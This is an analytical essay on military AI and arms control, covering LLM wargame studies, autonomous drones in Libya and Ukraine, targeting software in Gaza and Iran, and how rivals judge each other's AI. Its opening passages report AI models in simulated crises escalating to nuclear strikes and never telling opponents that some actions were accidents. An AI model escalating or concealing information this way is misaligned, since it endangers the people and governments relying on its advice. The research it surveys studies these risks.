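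All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the player had intended. This caused the other two cases, in which GPT-5.2 had chosen levels 725 and 950.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when there was a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight games with a deadline and in one of six open-ended games, counting its game against itself as two. If the deadline made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

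The deadline may not have been the only cause. The open-ended games concerned wavering alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. The tournament had no matched games that differed only in whether they had a deadline, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the story. But GPT-5.2 also held back in early rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario without an enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

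Because GPT-5.2 had shown restraint earlier, the other models predicted that it would continue to do so. In one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes. A government that judged a rival's AI by its record in calmer conditions could also underestimate how far it would escalate.

The accidents are at least as relevant to risk reduction. They affected 18 of the 21 games, and only the model whose action had gone wrong knew that it was an accident. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. On Fearon's argument, an opponent would have had little reason to believe such an explanation anyway, because a model that had acted deliberately could have offered the same one just as easily.

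### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results but did not get them at first. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and could make any move they could describe. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

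League and Dawson therefore suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne's games, theirs let players set their own goals and invent their own moves. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) think the training data is a likely cause. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, most of which deals with threats and resolve, and much less with how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also tend to overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and to discuss their doubts in private.

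Both explanations could be right. If League and Dawson used the same models throughout, training data alone cannot explain why only their last version led to nuclear use. But an instruction to win a dispute might bring out patterns that the models learned from the literature and would not otherwise show.

The rules of Payne's game probably also contributed. Each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' escalation ratings, and a side that gets 5 points ahead wins. When Claude played itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. Two turns later it threatened the other side's cities, an action rated 850, while its opponent chose one rated 350, and it won the game. Both sides lose forces in combat, but victory depends on territory, and the number of people killed does not affect the score.

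These rules may help explain Payne's finding that no model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory actions. A player who proposes a ceasefire, which is worth −15, loses ground to any opponent who keeps fighting. The models did not see the numbers, but they saw how territory changed after each turn and could have worked out that concessions would lose them territory.

Prompts can also encourage models to escalate. Players in the scenario about an expected nuclear attack were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that struck first may simply have been following the briefing.

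The scoring system also affects how much escalation researchers find. In Rivera and colleagues' system, a country that makes one conciliatory move and one show of force ends the day with a score of 2, which counts as escalation. It would take 30 conciliatory moves to cancel out one nuclear strike. These weights are defensible, because a nuclear strike does far more harm than a diplomatic visit does good, but they make a positive average hard to avoid. Rivera and colleagues therefore calculated results with two other scoring systems.

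To find out which feature causes escalation, researchers need to change one at a time.

| Possible cause | How it could raise escalation | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A player told to win has less reason to compromise | The same game with assigned goals and with goals the players set |
| Menu | A listed nuclear strike is an option the player need not think of | The same game with a menu and with free-form moves |
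| Scoring | The harsher move gains territory | The same game with and without that reward |
| Deadline | The player has no later chance to recover | The same crisis with and without a time limit |
| Wording or language | Some phrases suggest force or restraint | The same history with one phrase changed or translated |
| Model | Training differs between models | The same game with several models |

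A few studies have begun to test whether the language of a prompt changes what models recommend in a conflict. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same history of a fictional conflict and asks for the next move, changing only the language. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The history was fixed, so the models' earlier choices could not have caused the difference.

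*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) presents eight models with a dispute over Greenland. Prompts that emphasised coercion made all eight escalate more, and prompts that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. Researchers can therefore make the same model look more or less aggressive by changing how they describe the situation. The study counts economic pressure and hostile rhetoric as escalation, so its rates are not comparable with Payne's.

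League and Dawson propose several hundred games with one fixed model and one scenario, varying whether players set their own goals or Red has orders to win, and whether players choose moves from a menu. With 400 games, each of the four combinations would get 100. If, for example, nuclear use occurred in 5% of games when players set their own goals and 60% when Red had orders to win, with or without a menu, the goal would be the main cause. If use rose only when Red had both orders to win and a menu, neither alone could explain the increase. Repeating one version would not identify the cause, because every copy of a model has the same biases.

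### What a model's record tells a rival

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about people, but argue that leaders will increasingly make decisions with AI's help, so the models' behaviour is worth studying in itself. If A's leaders consult a model during a crisis, B has good reason to learn what that model is likely to recommend.

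Fujimoto and Benz point out that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They conclude that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if states used such models for military decisions today. That conclusion seems too broad, since inspectors could still count missiles whatever the models advised. It is more convincing for agreements about the advice itself, such as a promise to use only models that never recommend striking first.

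B could predict that advice from games only if it knew the model's exact version, the instructions A gives it, the language A uses and the kind of information it receives. If A disclosed all of this, B could run thousands of simulated crises to find one in which the model's advice is to back down. League and Dawson expect the side that better understands how the other makes decisions to have a strategic advantage, so A has a reason to keep these details secret.

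This knowledge also goes out of date. By May 2026, three months after Payne published, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* had tested newer models from all three companies whose models he used. Games played by models produce facts about AI, but only about a particular version under particular rules and instructions. A finding would be more useful for arms control if it held across several models and under different wording, menus of actions and scoring.

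### Crises that rivals face together

In the games run by CSIS and by Lamparth and colleagues, the researchers decided how the rival would behave. Without Chinese players, a game about China mostly shows what its designers think China would do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American perspective, and CSIS says future games should ideally include more players from other countries.

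CSIS recommends joint tabletop exercises as part of unofficial dialogues, in which participants do not speak for their governments. It thinks the United States and China would do better to discuss how automation affects escalation before a crisis over Taiwan than after one.

A joint exercise about A's and B's drones might begin with one of B's drones losing its radio link and destroying a lorry on A's side of the border. Each team writes down what it thinks happened, what it would do in the next hour and what message from the other side would change its mind. If A's drones always fly home when they lose contact, A's team might assume that B's do too and conclude that the attack was deliberate. B's team, knowing that its drones can continue their mission without contact, might assume that A would suspect a fault.

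Comparing these answers would expose the misunderstanding without either side showing its code. Each team would also see the other discover it, which couldn't happen if each country ran its own game separately.

The players would have the same reasons as the rivals in Fearon's model to misstate their plans, so what a team says it would do is weak evidence. What it says it finds confusing is probably more reliable, because a team that lied about this might receive misleading messages in a real crisis. But an honest answer can also reveal a weakness. If A's team admits that it would need six hours to decide whether an attack was accidental, B learns how much time it could gain by pretending an attack was a mistake.

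Organisers can lower the stakes by using fictional countries or by having each team play the other's side. B's officials could then see how A's officials imagine them, while A's officials say little about their own plans. However, players may behave differently when no real interests are involved.

Whether a wargame's lessons reach a government depends on who attends. A retired general may speak more freely than a serving one but have no authority to change procedures. A serving official could report the lessons to a ministry, but nobody might consult the report in a crisis. A change in practice would be better evidence that the lessons had reached the government. For example, states might agree on a hotline message to send when a drone attacks after losing its communications link.

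A game could lead to such an agreement even if it taught neither side anything new about the technology. The two governments would share a name for one danger and a way to report it, which could prevent an accident from turning into a war. They would still not know how often B's drones attack after losing contact. To learn that, A would need B's test results or a record of what the drones had done in battle.

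## What use in war reveals

In some ways combat is the best test of a weapon, because the enemy, jamming, weather and operator fatigue are real, while peacetime trials can only imitate them. But the side that used the weapon keeps the records, the manufacturer may get some of them, and the enemy sees what hit it, so everyone else depends on what these three choose to disclose.

### A drone in Libya

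In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and pushed back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, who had been attacking the city since the previous April. More than a year later, news outlets reported that robots might have hunted people there on their own for the first time. Their source was a short passage in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page study mostly about violations of UN sanctions.

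The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, operators had programmed these weapons to attack without needing a data link.

The passage describes something the drones could do but doesn't identify an attack in which one did it. The "or" also leaves unclear whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary remote-controlled drone hit any particular convoy.

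The evidence available to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya could hardly have settled the matter. For its account of the campaign, the panel listed confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank publications, its own analysis and social media. The pandemic restricted its travel, and it did not reach Libya until late November 2020, eight months after the offensive began. Photographs of wreckage allowed it to identify one type of drone with more than 80% confidence, but wreckage does not show which mode a drone was in when it crashed.

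Theatrum Belli, a French site on military affairs, doubted that anyone could claim that the drones were fully autonomous without having intercepted their radio traffic. Even an intercept might not have settled the question, because radio silence during the final dive could mean either that the drone chose its own target or that an operator chose one just before the link dropped.

Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a Verge article in which two specialists interpret the same passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald thought the Kargu-2 was capable of autonomous use but that nobody outside knew whether it had happened. Kallenborn conceded that the "Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." McDonald also pointed out that the government's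 forces were firing howitzers and long-range rockets in the same battle, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

The manufacturer's statements don't help much. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) notes that the company, STM, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the UN report, but said afterwards that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. Both statements could be true if the drone has an autonomous mode that STM's customers don't use, but a company has commercial reasons for making either one.

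The people who launched the drones presumably know which mode they used. Haftar's troops learned that the new weapons could break up a retreat, but they would have learned the same from manually controlled drones.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine has produced far more data. Many of its attack drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot may lose control just before impact. Last-mile guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot locks on to a target, and software then flies the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails.

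Autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. The Kyiv Independent reports a similar claim by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, sells such software.

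| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, main finding | 10–20% | 70–80% | A study built on interviews |
| CSIS, front-line operators | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for very skilled pilots | Not given | The operators' own estimates |
| Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | A vendor's preliminary results from one brigade |

These figures agree fairly well, but they may not be independent, because officers and manufacturers talk to each other. They also lack flight counts and a description of who flew which drones.

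The choice of pilots alone could distort the comparison. Suppose an army gives its first guided drones to pilots who would hit 40% of their targets without the software, and they then hit 75%. The software has nearly doubled their success rate, but comparing them with average pilots, who hit 15%, makes the increase look fivefold. The bias could also run the other way. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the guided drones in a day or less, and if novices are getting these results, the comparison understates the software's effect.

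The hit rate also depends on which drones the army counts. If it launches 100, loses 40 before they can lock on and hits with 45 of the remaining 60, the rate is 75% of the drones that locked on but 45% of those launched. A seller will prefer the first figure, while a commander deciding how many drones to buy needs the second. A "hit" here also means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably strike the tank but may not strike where the armour is thin.

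CSIS adds that a guided mission needs only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These counts nearly restate the hit rates, so they are not separate confirmation. If each drone hits 12% of the time, a target takes about eight drones on average, and at 75% it takes between one and two.

Such numbers can grow as others repeat them. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it acquired that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, and put the resulting increase in killing power at twelve-fold. But if half of a fleet becomes three to four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, the whole fleet scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. A foreign ministry that relied on the published twelve-fold figure would badly overestimate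 the Ukrainian army's gain.

The guidance very probably helps, since it removes a known cause of failure and the army kept ordering more of it. Only people with the flight records can say how much.

Few people have access to the data and software behind Ukraine's military AI. CSIS describes how the military selects data from the defence ministry's collection and lets companies train their models on it inside a protected environment. Companies also gather their own footage at the front or take it from social media. Developers encrypt the software on the drones because the enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks, and one widely used guidance system won't work unless the pilot enters a PIN before the mission. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that Russian engineers who recover a crashed Ukrainian drone may learn how it was built without learning how its software would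 have behaved.

### How far autonomy has gone

In early 2025, CSIS found that full autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield. Ukrainian sources often call a drone "autonomous" when they mean only that nobody is on board. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People called it the first fully unmanned operation, but soldiers steered the machines remotely.

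The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and retrain the model for new surroundings. The Kyiv Independent compared last-mile guidance to the tracking focus on a decent camera.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The systems run on cheap single-board computers, including one that costs about $100. Hobbyists buy computers this cheap by post, so arms control inspectors could not track them.

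Kyiv's residents know that the drones came, but whether any of them picked its own target that day depends, as in Libya, on software that the attacker controls. A drone that can select targets may still have flown to coordinates that a person typed in.

Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, although such drones work better at night. Kryzhanivska cites Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst, who thinks Russia was testing and calibrating the cameras that guide the drones to their targets, and using videos that residents posted online to see what it had hit. This is an inference from the timing. Luzghin thinks the daylight attacks were also meant to frighten people, and the two purposes are hard to tell apart from outside.

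### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support systems are software, so outsiders can't photograph them the way they can a drone. Outsiders know about Israeli targeting software in Gaza only from the army's statements and from soldiers who talked to reporters, and the two accounts conflict.

In November 2023 the Israeli army acknowledged using a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, which it described as a way to produce targets quickly with automatic tools. The better-known system, Lavender, became public through a leak. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Bode cites the investigation as evidence of how such software can turn soldiers into cogs. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as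 37,000. They said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then allowed its wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

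The officers and the army agree that software compiled intelligence about individuals and that analysts acted on the result. They disagree about whether the software ranked people and how much the analysts added, and nobody outside the army can check either point. The officers were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process, and the army has an obvious interest in having its version believed.

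The 90% figure should be read as cautiously as the Ukrainian hit rates. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. The main problem is how the checkers decided whether a name was correct. They presumably compared the names with other intelligence, which could be wrong in the same way as Lavender's data, and they needed some rule for whether, say, a policeman paid by Hamas counted as a militant. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a random sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points. The figure also covers only the people the system marked, not the relatives and neighbours whom a correctly aimed bomb would also kill.

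A disputed account can come to be treated as fact once it enters the literature. A table of military AI systems in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Lavender as "deployed" for command and control, without noting that the army disputes what the system does.

In 2026 the United States used AI in its war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said publicly in March that they were using a variety of AI tools to sift data, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. The Washington Post, citing people familiar with Maven, reported that the system had helped propose and rank targets. This leaked account is compatible with Cooper's official statement.

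The pace of the bombing is a reason to ask how long people spent on each target, but the pace alone doesn't show the answer. American forces reported striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That would be too fast for careful review if one team handled every target, but 100 teams working in parallel would each have had almost two and a half hours per target. Planners had also probably chosen many of the targets long before the war.

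### Does experience correct mistaken beliefs?

One might expect all this use to teach armies roughly how far to trust their systems. The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a model of how that could happen in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. It compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works, and has three stages:

- **Overconfidence.** Users expect more than the technology can deliver and stop looking for errors. Horowitz's examples include the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, after crews trusted a false identification.
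- **Trust gap.** Accidents and disappointments lower expectations while the technology keeps improving, so people now trust it too little. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.
- **Calibration.** With time and experience, expectations come to match performance.

Horowitz is mainly concerned with nuclear forces, where he thinks the first stage is most dangerous. He calls the model notional and gives several exceptions. Some technologies improve steadily and never go through hype. An early accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. A little too much distrust may be useful in a missile-warning system because it keeps operators alert.

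In a survey experiment by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, about 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short briefing on a new system could therefore be worse than none if it gives an officer enough knowledge to feel confident but too little to notice mistakes.

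The survey supports the general idea better than the order of the stages, since its least experienced group began with distrust. It also sampled the public, whereas soldiers have training and face worse consequences from a wrong answer. People who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways from people who don't, so the result doesn't prove that teaching someone about AI would make them more careful.

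Experience corrects a belief about a machine only if users find out when the machine was wrong. Drone pilots in Ukraine often do, because they watch the target on video, see the drone miss and try again the same day. A unit that flies hundreds of guided drones a month can probably estimate its own hit rate quite well. An analyst who approves a name on a target list may never learn whether the man killed was a militant. After a thousand approvals with so little feedback, the analyst is likely to become faster without becoming a better judge. The problem is worse in nuclear early warning, where there has never been a real attack to learn from.

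*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, gives a more general reason for doubt. Commercial AI does well because companies have abundant data, many chances to practise and courts that enforce the rules, whereas wars are rare, confusing and lawless. Lindsay cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the American missile-defence programme. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. In Vietnam, for example, programmers had left debugging notes on the walls of trucks carrying computers. A war of 30 to 90 minutes between missiles and interceptors would leave no time for such repairs.

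The war in Ukraine is a partial counterexample to this argument. It has lasted for years, and companies update their software during it. Skydio, an American manufacturer, sent drones that Russian jammers easily defeated in 2022, because it had designed them to US requirements from a time when jamming was a minor concern. According to CSIS, Skydio's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times and built a model that resists jamming.

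But both sides adapt their decoys and camouflage, so developers have to keep retraining their recognition programs. Suppose a program hits 75% of targets in spring, falls to 35% in summer when the enemy changes its decoys, and recovers to 75% in autumn after an update. The average is about 62%, which was not the true rate in any season. An army that stopped measuring in spring would overestimate the program's accuracy in summer, however much combat it had seen.

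Lessons from one war may also mislead an army in the next, because a program tuned for one setting can fail in another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of this, and also worry that states unsure what their AI weapons can do may look for a conflict to test them in. They give no example of a war that began this way, though Luzghin's reading of the attacks on Kyiv would be a milder version, in which a state already at war chooses some of its attacks to collect data.

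Arms control would require each side to have a well-calibrated view of the other's military AI, and combat does little to provide one. A Russian crew knows when a drone has hit its vehicle and can count the wrecks of drones that missed, but it can't easily tell which drones had guidance software. Governments that aren't fighting know less, and much of their information comes from companies trying to sell their products. So the Ukrainian pilots could reach Horowitz's third stage while planners in those governments, reading about twelve-fold gains, are still in the first.

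### How practice becomes a norm

Use in war also changes what people regard as normal. Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, argues that for decades governments have been settling how much human control over weapons is enough, mostly without discussing it. They do this by designing weapons, using them, and treating the result as acceptable.

Bode bases this on public information about three kinds of system. Air defences are the oldest. Navies wanted protection from low-flying missiles that people were too slow to stop, so from the 1960s engineers automated more of the work. At least 89 states now have air defence systems. In the more automated ones, the operator mostly watches, has little to do for long periods, and may then have a few seconds to approve or stop an attack. Bode links these conditions to failures including the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and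 2020.

Loitering munitions, such as the Kargu-2, circle over an area before they attack. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, so the scene may change completely between launch and strike. Many appear able to attack without a human decision, even if their makers say that a human always decides. The same pattern appears earlier, in the decision-support systems that analysts use when choosing whom or what to attack.

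In each case a human stays in the process but has less time, information or understanding than the word "control" suggests. Bode concludes that this reduced role is now the accepted norm. Nobody chose this norm, and a later treaty requiring "human control" might just ratify what armies were already doing. In the running example, if A and B spend five years approving each drone attack in two seconds, their diplomats may sincerely agree that two seconds is enough to count as approval.

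A weakness of this argument is that it infers the norm from behaviour. Armies also do things they believe are wrong, or act because they see no alternative. Better evidence that reduced control has become acceptable would be governments defending it openly, and in the cases above they mostly don't. STM, the Israeli army and Cooper all acted as if they needed to be seen to have human control. STM stopped advertising an autonomous mode and stressed the role of its operators, the Israeli army insisted that analysts check every target, and Cooper insisted that humans decide what to shoot.

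That is some evidence that the norm still has influence. But none of the three said how long the human has to decide or how often the human says no, so their statements are also consistent with Bode's account. The norm may strongly require that a human take part while barely defining what the human has to do.

A more hopeful view is that use in war will lead to rules because it will produce victims. Earlier campaigns against weapons such as landmines had casualty figures, photographs and survivors who could testify. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, points out that campaigners against autonomous weapons have none of these. They have used the Libyan case to argue that such weapons already exist, although whether the drone acted autonomously remains an open question.

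People can see the harm from these weapons without being able to tell that AI was involved. A landmine injury is recognizable as one, but survivors of a bombing can't tell whether software proposed the target, and the army that knows can decline to say. Unless a government releases a record of how it chose the target, or an insider leaks one, the public will direct its anger at the war or the commander rather than the software.

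Well-documented harm has not always been enough to produce a limit, either. The world knew within days that the hundreds of people aboard the three airliners were dead, but no treaty limits automation in air defence. One reason may be that investigators could blame many causes, including frightened crews and bad procedures. Limits don't always require victims first, though. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

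These few cases support Bode's view on timing. Practice builds up every day a system is in use, but harm builds support for a limit only when someone can show what caused it. A government that wants more than two seconds of human attention would therefore do better to say so before two seconds becomes routine for its army.

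## How rivals judge each other's AI from outside

Intelligence agencies rarely see a rival's weapons software in use, so they infer what it can do from purchases, articles, parades, exercises and wreckage. Western researchers have studied China most. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's military AI is unusually hard to analyse because the technology is mostly intangible and changes quickly, and China keeps it secret. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that no outsider can accurately measure how far AI has spread through China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

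### What an analyst can observe

An analyst in state A may want to know whether state B's drones can attack without an operator's approval. B won't disclose this, but it leaves evidence that the analyst can study.

| What A observes | What it suggests | What A still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A call for bids on software that recognises vehicles | B wants the capability | Whether anyone delivered it, and whether it works |
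| Articles by B's officers about jamming | B's experts see a problem that autonomy could solve | Whether the authors know about secret programmes |
| An exercise in which drones fly on under jamming | The drones can navigate without a radio link | Whether they chose targets or flew to coordinates typed in beforehand |
| New drones in a parade | B has built at least a few airframes | What software they run |
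| Imports of advanced chips | B can train or run larger models | Who uses the chips |
| A large new data centre | Roughly how much computing power B has | What runs inside |
| A crashed drone | Its sensors and processor, and perhaps its code | Which mode B's other drones are in today |

Calls for bids can show in detail what a military wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and others were for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. The requests don't show whether any supplier produced something that worked or whether the PLA adopted it.

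The requests are also a skewed sample. The PLA published them partly to reach companies outside its usual defence industry, so they probably over-represent what its regular suppliers couldn't provide, and they leave out classified contracts. None was for a major weapons system. "AI-related" here includes virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so the 9,000 requests are not a count of AI weapons. The documents have since gone offline, which makes the findings hard for others to check.

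Parades are much less informative. Drones and autonomous combat aircraft were the focus of China's parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Holmes (2020) recalls in *Article Review 145* that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships looked weaker, although they were better, because they kept their missiles inside the hull. An observer could at least have asked what was inside the hull, whereas two drones on a lorry can look identical even if only one of them can recognise a tank.

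### Whether to show a weapon or hide it

B also chooses what A gets to see. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, discuss "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an enemy knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may not. A state can't deter anyone with such a method while hiding it. If the state claims to have one without proof, its rival may not believe it, and if it proves the claim, the rival can fix the flaw.

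Green and Long suggest asking how easily a state could replace a capability it reveals, and how easily a rival could counter that capability. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States needed years to recover part of its ability to track them. In 1983 the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept this traffic was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures. Green and Long find in a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, that states are more likely to show a capability when it can be duplicated and the rival's ability to respond is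 in doubt.

States usually have more reason to hide a military advantage that depends on software than to reveal it. Suppose state A discovers a radio signal that sends state B's drones home. If A demonstrates the signal, B may be afraid to attack, but only until its engineers fix the fault. Making a submarine fleet quieter takes years, but B might update its drones overnight, and A would then have neither a weapon nor a deterrent. A therefore has good reason to keep the signal secret, and B goes on relying on drones that would fail against A. If they quarrel, both may expect to win, as in Fearon's example of two overconfident states.

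If state B's AI can be fooled, B has reason not to demonstrate it, because state A could learn from the demonstration what its decoys have to beat. A also has reason to hide any fault it finds in B's AI, because B could fix the fault once it knew. That reason is weaker when the fix is slow. If B can fix the fault only by collecting images for a whole winter, A could reveal it in December and still deter B until spring.

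A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft were real while feeding it false details about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. This account relies partly on the word of a man who helped run the deception, and stealth would have been hard to counter even without it. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state may reveal something so that rivals waste money defending against a threat they only half understand. Such tactics probably make honest disclosure harder, because a rival that knows about them has to wonder why it is being shown anything.

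Secrecy also causes problems at home. Holmes points out that troops who never practise with a hidden weapon may use it badly. Green and Long describe American wargames in which many players lacked clearance for the secret programmes and had to trust that they would work. One wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". A diplomat who also lacked clearance could negotiate a limit without knowing what their own side would be giving up.

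### The missile gap and its correction

The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a well-documented case of overestimation. In a national intelligence estimate of August 1958, US agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, based largely on what Soviet industry could build. By June 1961 the official estimate of launchers in service was 50 to 100. The Air Force thought there were more and the Navy thought there were far fewer, though both had much the same evidence. A large Soviet force would have helped justify the Air Force's budget more than the Navy's.

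American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960. In September 1961, a new US estimate based largely on their pictures put the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile launchers at 10 to 25. That was still too high, since the Soviet Union had four.

A month later the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was well ahead. The Soviet leaders had always known how few missiles they had, and now they knew that American officials knew it too. The two governments were much closer to a common understanding, but this did not ease tensions. Historians often list the exposure of Soviet weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

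Satellites could settle the argument because it was about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The first ones were huge, stood at fixed sites and needed railways to supply them, and the United States could photograph the sites repeatedly without permission.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably an estimate of computing power. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), proposes measuring National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country's computers can keep producing model output of a given quality. It also proposes tracking how fast a government could redirect that capacity in an emergency. Such figures could correct a false rumour that B has ten times as much computing power as A. But A would learn little from them about B's drones, which might run on $100 computers like those in the Russian drones that struck Kyiv.

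Public models offer another check that has no Cold War parallel. Some of the PLA's requests were for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. American analysts can run the same models to learn roughly what the PLA is starting from, but not what it has added or whether its officers use the result. A would learn more from stolen drone software, but the information would be good only until the next update, and A couldn't publish it without revealing the theft to B. None of these methods can reveal a drone's mode the way satellites revealed missiles.

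Without such a check, a state can overestimate or underestimate its rival. Suppose A thinks between 100 and 600 of B's drones can attack without a radio link. If A assumes the worst and builds 600 of its own when B has only 100, B faces six times its own number and starts building too. If A assumes 100 and B has 600, A may start a fight and lose. The Soviet Union made this second kind of mistake when it underestimated how easily its submarines could be found. Agencies may lean towards exaggeration because missing a threat tends to end more careers than raising a false alarm. Accurate information does not always stop an arms race either, since two states may learn that they are closely matched.

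### What experts on each side believe

A state's reaction depends on what it believes about its rival, so researchers have tried to find out what Chinese experts think. They often read journals because official plans may be "cheap talk", as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a later CSET study, reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. They complained that China had not fought a war in over four decades and so lacked combat data, that some military records existed only on paper, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation. Bresnick calls this view an "inverse anxiety", since American experts were increasingly worried that China had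 overtaken the United States.

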